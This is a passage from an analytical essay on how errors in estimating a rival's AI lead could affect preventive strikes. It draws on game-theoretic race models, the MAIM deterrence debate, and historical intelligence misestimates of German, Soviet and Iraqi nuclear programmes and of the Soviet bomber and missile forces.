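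A rival that expects to catch up soon has good reason to wait and avoid conflict, while one that believes it never will has less to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. If both sides underestimate how long the lead will last, the mistake can therefore calm the rival but alarm the frontrunner.

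### Information in race models

Most formal models of AI competition are about how much caution competitors will give up to win, rather than about strikes. In the best-known one, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, every team suffers a catastrophe.

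Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information hazard. A version with two states shows why it arises. In this version, each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each state considers losing the race at least as bad as a catastrophe.

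If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a caution of 0.5. Cutting its caution by 0.01 would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%, but it would also lower the chance that its AI is safe by the same 2%. The risk of catastrophe is 50%.

If both states know both capabilities, the frontrunner sets its caution equal to the size of its lead. If it were any more cautious, the rival could overtake it by taking greater risks. A lead of 0.7 gives a 30% risk of catastrophe, while a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% risk. Openness therefore makes a race safer when the lead is large but much more dangerous when it is small. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 67%.

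A state that knows only its own capability sets its caution at half that capability, and the average risk is again 67%. The table below adds two variations. In one, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a state as its own. In the other, capabilities range from 0 to 2, so they matter more relative to caution.

| Assumptions | Neither capability known | Each state knows its own | Each state knows both |
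|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Losing is half as good as winning | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe, and capability matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a government with a large AI programme knows its own capability, so the practical question is how learning the rival's as well changes the risk. In these examples, this knowledge has no effect on the average risk when losing is as bad as catastrophe, lowers it when losing is more bearable, and raises it when capability matters more. The model therefore gives only weak support to a general warning against transparency.

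The model does show what misjudging the size of a lead can do. In the version where losing is as bad as catastrophe, a frontrunner that is ahead by 0.2 but believes it is ahead by 0.7 chooses a caution of 0.7. A rival that knows the truth can then win with a caution of just under 0.5. A frontrunner that instead mistakes a lead of 0.7 for one of 0.2 keeps its lead but runs an 80% risk of catastrophe rather than 30%.

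Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) study the same tension in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Roussel and colleagues cite both papers for the finding that a smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier, and for the view that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly tied.

These results don't carry over directly to strikes. In a race over safety, a frontrunner that believes it is far ahead can slow down and still expect to stay ahead, whereas under the strike condition the same belief favours an attack. Overrating only the size of a lead could therefore make a government more careful in developing its own AI and more willing to attack someone else's.

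### Pausing, racing and sabotage

Roussel and colleagues' own model gives two states a simpler choice, to pause the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or to race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and catastrophe costs *C*. When its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause too if:

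*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) *P* − 1

Here *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and σ is the model's measure of uncertainty. Between equal states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), a mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least about 1.6 when σ is 0.1, or about 0.8 when σ is 0.2. A state will pause even while its rival races if *C* is above about 8.9 when σ is 0.1, or about 2.2 when σ is 0.2. Greater uncertainty therefore makes pausing easier to justify.

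Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ instead measures how loosely victory depends on capability and speed. When that connection is loose, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Doubts about feasibility could plausibly discourage racing, but the equations don't include the possibility that both states fail. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

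The formula also shows how the rival's estimate of the lead could matter. With σ at 0.1, a frontrunner ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. Its rival then prefers to keep to the pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level. A rival that overrates the lead is therefore harder to persuade to pause, because racing seems to be its only chance. The frontrunner would keep to this pause whatever the value of *C*. This calculation treats each state as certain of its estimate. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap itself would make pauses more stable, but leave that for future work.

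Information matters most if the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning a race but fears that the other will race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and being left behind 0. A state holds back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections that show the other side's restraint can prevent a race that neither wants.

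In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance of this kind isn't enough, because each side does better by racing or sabotaging whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2026), covers both situations in one model. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model includes the returns that states earn before anyone reaches AGI and their beliefs about costs and when AGI will arrive. Those beliefs can affect whether the states face a problem of trust or a genuine conflict of interest.

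*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, comes closer to the question of attack. Root begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. This includes repetition, which often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes the growing danger of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others.

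Sabotage in Root's model follows from the payoffs, so correcting a false belief about the lead would prevent it only if the correction changed those payoffs. For example, a government might be dissuaded if it learned that its rival was too far behind to benefit from wonder weapons. Learning that the weapons were real and close would instead strengthen the case for sabotage.

### Watching for a bid for dominance

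Deterrence by the threat of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), works only if states can recognise a rival's bid for dominance in time. Arnold argues that they often couldn't.

He describes two kinds of error. A false positive, in which a state sees a threat that isn't there, could cause an unnecessary attack. For example, China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might wrongly conclude that China is surging ahead. A false negative, in which a state misses a real threat, could let a rival gain superintelligence unopposed. This might happen if American spies failed to detect a powerful new model design.

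Reducing either false alarms or missed threats usually increases the other. Suppose that one in ten large build-ups of computing power is a bid for dominance, and that an agency detects 90% of the bids but also raises the alarm over 20% of the harmless build-ups. Out of 100 build-ups, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so two in three alarms would be false. The agency could raise fewer false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more of the real bids.

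Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 showed this in January 2025. Progress may come in sudden bursts, leaving little time to react. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, the spying that MAIM needs could cause a crisis, or help the spying state catch up by stealing what it finds.

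Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence has these problems. Without MAIM, they argue, states would still spy on each other and consider sabotage, with fewer rules. MAIM's proposals include a clear ladder of responses, continuing talks about what would provoke sabotage, and inspections of data centres. A state that responded by mistake could then begin with a warning or a minor disruption rather than a missile strike.

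They also propose watching for a "recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, has argued that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. Even so, outsiders might struggle to see a recursion begin, because a laboratory could start one on computers it already owns. The data centre's power use and appearance in satellite images may be much the same whether humans or AI systems are doing the research.

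The reply convincingly argues that giving up MAIM would not make rivals' AI programmes any easier to observe, but it is less convincing as a defence of MAIM itself. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they recognise the danger, and they want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Both changes would make it easier to attack on the basis of a false alarm. Whether MAIM reduces the overall risk therefore depends on whether inspections and small first steps are in place before governments become willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states are unlikely to adopt verification without a strong reason, and expect deterrence to provide one.

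### Whether openness would help

Sarah Kreps makes the broader case for visibility in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues. States can count missiles, but progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. States that can't tell what a rival has tend to assume the worst and build up in response. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster route to AGI would shorten the ambiguous period, and that AGI might then help governments predict how others would react to their decisions.

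Kreps's conclusion depends on the race being both fast and open. She assumes that key governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the details of the models remain secret. She acknowledges that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may fall behind. She proposes small steps that others can verify, such as tracking computing power and energy use. Brundage's chapter gives a reason to doubt that this would keep pace with a fast race, since competitors already cut corners on safety and security to gain an advantage. A race that is both fast and secret would have few of the benefits Kreps describes.

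More openness can also either cause a strike or prevent one, depending on what the frontrunner already believes. In the earlier one-shot example, a frontrunner with a 55% chance of success strikes only if it puts the chance of the rival catching up and doing harm above about 67%. Suppose it thinks that chance is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average is 50%, so it waits. If inspections reveal the true figure, it will strike when that figure is 90%, which is half of all cases. But if it had started out 75% sure that the figure was 90%, its average would have been 70% and it would have struck without inspections. Inspections would then prevent a quarter of the strikes.

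Accurate information therefore makes an attack less likely if the rival is less dangerous than the frontrunner fears, and more likely if it is more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine either nuclear-armed superpower going to war over apparently harmless research in the other, but think war more likely if the other's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. The effect also depends on the kind of information. Showing how far a programme has progressed can calm an anxious frontrunner, while showing the location and weaknesses of its data centres makes an attack more likely to succeed.

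American planners have begun to discuss what Washington should do if China seems likely to reach AGI first. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, written for CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists but doesn't predict this. Besides the exercise on when to intervene, he recommends tracking the resources that go into AGI and the performance of leading systems, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missile and bomb attacks "the final option" and the most dangerous one.

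In that situation, the United States would have lost its lead or be about to lose it. It would have its strongest reason to strike, but might no longer have its advantage in cyber operations. It would also need to know that China was close. Stokes warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor observable to others, which would make it hard to tell a state approaching AGI from one that already has it. A government that waited for certainty could end up planning to attack a state that already had AGI.

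Planning of this kind also affects what the rival believes. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the idea "indistinguishable from terrorism", emphasised CNAS's closeness to official Washington, and warned that such proposals could later become policy. An editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect, since it may aim to discredit the proposal or discourage anyone from adopting it. But if they also believe such proposals could become policy, they have more reason to hide how close they are to AGI, which would make the estimate Stokes wants harder to get.

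## Estimates of rivals' nuclear programmes, and the attacks that followed or did not

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain feared that Germany's nuclear programme was ahead of theirs when it was far behind, and the Allies attacked it. Soon after the war, American forecasters made the opposite error, expecting the Soviet Union to take years longer to build a bomb than it did. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme.

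### The German programme

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, describes the project as a race against a supposed German bomb programme.

The Allies also tried to slow Germany's nuclear programme. German physicists got heavy water, which helps a reactor sustain a chain reaction, from the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. According to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, British commandos tried to sabotage the plant in 1942 but failed. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943, setting production back by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water out of Norway.

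Near the end of the war, an American mission called Alsos captured German nuclear scientists and their papers, and found that the scientists had not built a working reactor. The Allies had been well ahead of Germany while believing they were behind.

The Allies might have attacked even without this error. They were already at war with Germany, so raiding one more factory added little to their burden and could hardly provoke further retaliation. If *C* is 1, *R* is 0, *H* is 100 and a raid has an even chance of success, the strike condition is met when the chance of a German bomb is above 2%. An agency that thought Germany was probably far behind, but was not sure, would have recommended the same raids.

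### The Soviet bomb

Early forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. Manhattan Project director Leslie Groves predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The CIA's analysts expected a bomb sooner, but they were still wrong. The table gives their main estimates, as reported in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

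| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

In July 1948, the CIA thought that the American nuclear monopoly would most likely last another five years. It lasted another 14 months, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Even after the test, three days before Truman announced it, CIA analysts produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*).

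In the June 1947 estimate, an error about the size of the US lead can be separated from an error about the Soviet pace. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union then had, at best, a small reactor like the one the United States had started in December 1942. The United States had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to its first nuclear test. If the Soviet Union moved equally fast, which analysts treated as the worst case, it would have a bomb in January 1950.

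The first Soviet reactor actually started in December 1946, and the first test came 32 months later. The "worst case" matched the true pace almost exactly, and the January 1950 limit was only about five months too late, because analysts had dated the reactor's start too late. The mid-1953 estimate was nearly four years too late, probably because analysts expected shortages to make the Soviet programme much slower than the American one. Most of the error about how long the lead would last therefore came from misjudging the rival's pace.

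The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly without catching up. It was about four years behind when it started its reactor and still about four years behind when it tested its bomb. If a frontrunner's advantage in AI depends on the rival lacking one capability, such as a model that can find and exploit software flaws without help, that advantage could also disappear while the rival remains just as many months behind.

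Analysts expected the Soviet nuclear programme to progress slowly because they thought it lacked uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies of high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore of its own. The analysts didn't know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining poorer deposits in the Urals. Until at least 1950, they also believed that Soviet spies had gained nothing useful from the Manhattan Project.

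Analysts did have evidence that pointed the other way. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use on that scale except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that the calcium would suit a programme with two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed this possibility because such a programme would need more uranium than they thought the Soviet Union had, though they could instead have concluded that their uranium estimate was too low.

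The July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, mentions evidence that the Soviet Union had completed what looked like a plutonium extraction plant. Its drafters suggested that they might have misread it, or that the Soviet Union had built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract.

All five estimates predicted the bomb too late, but analysts carried the same assumption about uranium from one to the next, so the errors are weaker evidence of a general bias than five independent ones would be. An estimate of Chinese AI progress based on a count of imported chips could repeat the mistake if it missed domestic or smuggled chips. Analysts can guard against this by comparing the estimate with separate evidence, such as tests of Chinese models, and questioning the chip count when the two disagree.

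In his book on American atomic intelligence, reviewed by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton attributes the difference between the German and Soviet cases to organisation. Groves ran the intelligence effort against Germany from one office, while responsibility for the Soviet programme was scattered. That fits the poor use of the Bitterfeld reports. But the Allies were also invading Germany and could eventually question its scientists and search its laboratories, which they could not do in the Soviet Union.

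Washington had overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last, but soon after the Soviet test it underestimated the size of its remaining lead. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a 1950 American estimate credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs available for use against the United States, although the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

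### The debate on preventive war, 1945 to 1954

Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning favoured a preventive war against Stalin, like the one they thought the democracies should have fought against Hitler. Gentile writes in an article on American air power that the idea of preventive war became widespread after the Second World War and influenced military planning, although leaders often expressed it cryptically.

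Senior officials spoke more openly about attacking first after the Soviet test. In 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should consider starting "a war of aggression for peace", and the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying he needed only the order to attack, according to Time's *Background For War*. In 1953, a committee chaired by the retired general James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to reach a nuclear agreement and attacking if it refused. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* recounts that President Dwight Eisenhower quickly rejected this, but a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the question again in spring 1954.

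The United States kept its advantage after its monopoly ended. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours. Although it was too late to act before the Soviet Union had a bomb, advocates of war could therefore still argue that the United States should act before Soviet forces could do it serious damage.

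Bas and Coe suggest that the mistaken estimates helped to keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union before 1949. The beliefs of Truman and Groves, which were more complacent than the CIA's, support this. But the date of the Soviet bomb doesn't seem to have been central to policy. Steury counts about 80 estimates by CIA analysts between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet nuclear programme.

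The Soviet test corrected the error at once, and Washington responded by arming. Burr describes the lost monopoly as one of the things that prompted NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Open calls for preventive war increased once people knew the lead was shorter, as the one-shot model would predict, but the Korean War, which began in June 1950, could also explain the increase. The correction also came too late for the episode to be good evidence about the theory, because by then no attack could have prevented the first Soviet bomb.

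Doubts about whether an attack would work gave the United States a reason to wait, however long its atomic monopoly would last. It had few bombs in the first years after the war and no clear plan for using them. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. The Soviet army could still have invaded western Europe, so the United States would have started a long war on its allies' territory. In the strike model's terms, *p* was low and *R* was high.

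Those limits eased as the arsenal grew, but the growth was also a reason to wait. The CIA history quotes an American estimate that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952. Anyone who believed this could expect the United States to be in a better position after that.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* considers moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important restraint. The evidence includes presidents' public statements, but also that supporters of preventive war felt they had to disguise their views and that Anderson lost his command for stating his. Principle does not fully explain Eisenhower's refusal, though. In 1953 he objected to a policy paper's flat ban on aggressive force against Soviet-bloc territory, and the destructive power of the new weapons gave him a practical reason to avoid a major war.

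Washington also had reasons to think that *H*, the harm from a Soviet bomb, was lower than the advocates of war claimed. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin much less reckless than Hitler, and the CIA's analysts consistently judged that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury credits the analysts with calming Western governments. The same office misjudged Soviet capabilities, but its correct judgment of Soviet intentions may have done more to keep the peace than its mistake about the bomb did.

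Before the Soviet test in August 1949, the United States had several reasons not to attack, including the mistaken estimate that a Soviet bomb was still years away, so nobody can tell how much the estimate contributed. After the test, the estimate no longer applied and the American arsenal grew much larger, but Truman and Eisenhower still refused to attack. The other reasons were evidently enough on their own by then, which makes it less likely that the estimate had been decisive earlier.

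### Estimates of other countries' programmes

The Soviet case might be unusual, so several researchers have compared estimates across many countries. They disagree about which kind of error is more common.

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, examined American estimates of the nuclear capabilities of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery found that the estimates were too high for nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. He and Adam Mount published the research in 2014 as *Misestimation*. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the United States as having overestimated some programmes and underestimated others.

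Montgomery thinks existing policy often distorts the analysis. He points out that American warnings about North Korea's uranium enrichment became more serious in the early 2000s, just as Washington took a harder line. The timing alone can't show which caused which, because new evidence could have changed both the policy and the estimate. The example also looks weaker now, because in November 2010, soon after Koch's article, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant.

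Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from archives and declassified documents. He wrote in Good Authority that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates of nuclear progress had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 American assessments made between 1957 and 1966. About 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved sharply in the 1960s as analysts learned from earlier mistakes.

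The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery counts countries, so an exaggerated programme counts the same whether analysts misjudged it once or for decades. Bollfrass counts estimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* is about whether states intended to build weapons, not how fast they were progressing. Washington has little doubt that China intends to build advanced AI, so that study's 80% is little guide to how well Washington can estimate the size or duration of its lead.

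A high rate of correct estimates can also hide the error that matters most. Suppose an agency reports every year for 20 years that a rival won't test a bomb in the next 12 months, and the rival tests one in the 20th year. The agency is right 95% of the time, but gives no warning of the test.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and describes errors in both directions. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts thought India would probably decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years and could have about a dozen by 1970. India was still about two decades from having that many. In 1969, British analysts promised policymakers at least six months' warning of an Indian test, unless it was only a demonstration, but they gave no warning before India's first explosion in May 1974.

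A minority of those judgments were clear overestimates, and analysts tended to exaggerate the risk only when they expected an arms race. Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes. Both findings are discouraging for AI, where the main rival's programme is large and governments already describe the competition as a race. They are less useful for predicting whether a frontrunner would overrate or underrate its lead. The arms-race finding mainly concerns whether a country will decide to build a weapon, and analysts who exaggerate a rival's intentions can still underestimate its speed, as happened in the Soviet case.

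Bollfrass's work also offers some support for openness. Assessments tended to be better where international inspections were stricter, even when inspectors checked only declared civilian sites. The treaty commitments a government refused to make were also informative, because they indicated which options it wanted to keep.

### Iraq

The United States underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and made the opposite error 12 years later. American aircraft bombed many nuclear sites during the 1991 war, but Fuhrmann notes that some facilities survived partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived largely intact, and the US Navy had to attack it with cruise missiles in 1993.

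The 1991 Gulf War was fought over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so the underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme neither caused nor prevented the attack, but it did make the bombing less effective. A frontrunner that doesn't know the full extent of a rival's programme may overestimate both its lead and its chance of destroying the programme.

An earlier attack may have contributed to this ignorance. In 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor under international safeguards that most observers saw as the centre of Iraq's programme. The enrichment work that the United States faced in the 1990s did not depend on that reactor. If a strike on known sites leads a rival to continue elsewhere in secret, the attacker gains some delay but loses much of its ability to judge how long it will last.

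Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had restarted a nuclear programme it no longer had. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* gives two reasons the truth was hard to see. Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, and it had deceived inspectors before. After 1991, analysts had good reason to suspect that a lack of evidence meant concealment, but this correction for their earlier error biased their judgment once Iraq's programme had ended.

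The 2003 estimate helped to justify a war, and according to Koch, President George W. Bush later called the decision to fight on faulty intelligence the biggest regret of his presidency. But a correct estimate might not have stopped him. If Montgomery is right that policy distorts intelligence, the desire to confront Iraq may have caused some of the error. Iraq was also far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a much smaller perceived threat could make war seem worthwhile against Iraq than against China.

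### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that attacks were more likely when a state felt highly threatened by the prospect of a rival's bomb. Previous violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target and divergent foreign policy interests all increased the risk. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. In 2020, other researchers reran the original data and code and reproduced the result on violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

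The finding on retaliation is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, and the United States considered bombing North Korea's in 1994. Fuhrmann himself writes that the prospect of severe military consequences was part of the reason it attacked neither. India approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. A dataset that groups attacks with plans for attacks can show which threats make leaders consider force, but it may hide the consequences that deter them from using it. For a frontrunner in AI, the step from planning an attack to ordering one matters most.

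The three risk factors also describe relations between the states, and none of them is the attacker's estimate of how close the rival was to a bomb, so the data may not distinguish a leader who exaggerated the danger from one who judged it correctly. Researchers would need to know what each government believed, how close the rival really was, and what the government did, including in the many cases where nobody proposed an attack. They can seldom establish how close the rival was after a successful strike, because the strike destroys the programme whose progress they would have to measure. For example, they can't tell from the record of Osirak when Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

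There are also few cases. When Fuhrmann wrote his survey, states had attacked nuclear facilities little more than a dozen times. Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons, and several involved the same reactor or the same pair of enemies. Israel and the United States carried out more attacks in June 2025, when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Plans that leaders considered and dropped are known only if someone revealed them, so secretive governments probably appear more restrained than they were.

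Almost all of the targets lacked nuclear weapons, unlike both the United States and China. Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, but did not attack. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme in Fuhrmann's survey was in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant, and none came close to it.

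## American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles

The first Soviet atomic test came earlier than American analysts had expected. Over the next decade they made the opposite mistake twice, forecasting hundreds of Soviet bombers and then hundreds of Soviet missiles that had not been built by the predicted dates. The United States stayed ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, but many of its officials and politicians believed it was falling behind.

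### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at an air show in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, US Air Force analysts then assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many Bisons as it flew that day.

The analysts turned this count into a forecast by estimating how many aircraft the Fili plant in Moscow, which made all the Bisons, could produce. They knew the plant's size from German reconnaissance photographs taken in the Second World War, and they worked out how many aircraft an efficient plant with that much floor space could make. They assumed that Fili ran two shifts and would speed up with practice, as American factories did, and that the Soviet Union would then open a second plant. On these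 assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint judgment, gave that figure. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

American targeting studies had separately concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States effectively. Analysts assumed it wanted that ability, so they trusted the production forecast and doubted evidence against it.

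CIA economists under Edward Proctor found such evidence on the bombers' tails. Photographs showed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings indicated production dates, which left too little time to build the missing aircraft. The plant was therefore making Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force assumed batches of ten. Either the air show was a fluke or the Soviet Union had flown every Bison it had. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the same bombers flew past repeatedly to deceive the attachés, but Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed this.

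In October 1963, American analysts put the Soviet force at 95 to 105 Bisons and 85 to 100 Bear turboprop bombers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963). Even counting tankers, that was at most 205 aircraft, more than two years after the date by which analysts had expected 500.

### The missile gap

The Air Force defended its bomber forecast until 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Analysts could then explain why the predicted bombers had not appeared by assuming that the Soviet Union had put its effort into missiles. Kaplan argues that they kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

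The "missile gap" was the fear that the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. The table compares successive estimates with the actual number of Soviet launchers, as given in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 |
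|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 | – |
| August 1960 | About 50–200, not agreed | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | – | – | – |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

The first forecast is for missiles and the later ones are for launchers. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree, and the CIA's director preferred a figure of 400.

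Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union was expected to have 500 missiles. In a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who helped write the estimates, gives a date between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Kaplan gives the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviet Union mounted a crash programme. Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Air Force expected 500 by 1960 and the CIA only 100. The CIA's figure of 100 may refer to an earlier stage of the build-up that Stoertz describes.

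Sources also differ on what the Soviet Union actually had. Parkinson and Potter give four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, and the 1963 estimate also lists only four launchers for the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, all at one complex. Thielmann writes that the first missile went on duty in January 1960 and that the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of that year. His lower figure is for a later date than the first count of four, so growth cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that two of the four launchers had no missile on duty. Either way, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, according to Thielmann.

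The February 1960 forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, but only two or three years too early. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, and American analysts expected it to have 205 to 235 a year later, so it would have passed through the forecast range between those dates. When a rival's force is growing from almost nothing, a moderate error in timing can produce a very large error in numbers.

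### Why the forecasts were wrong

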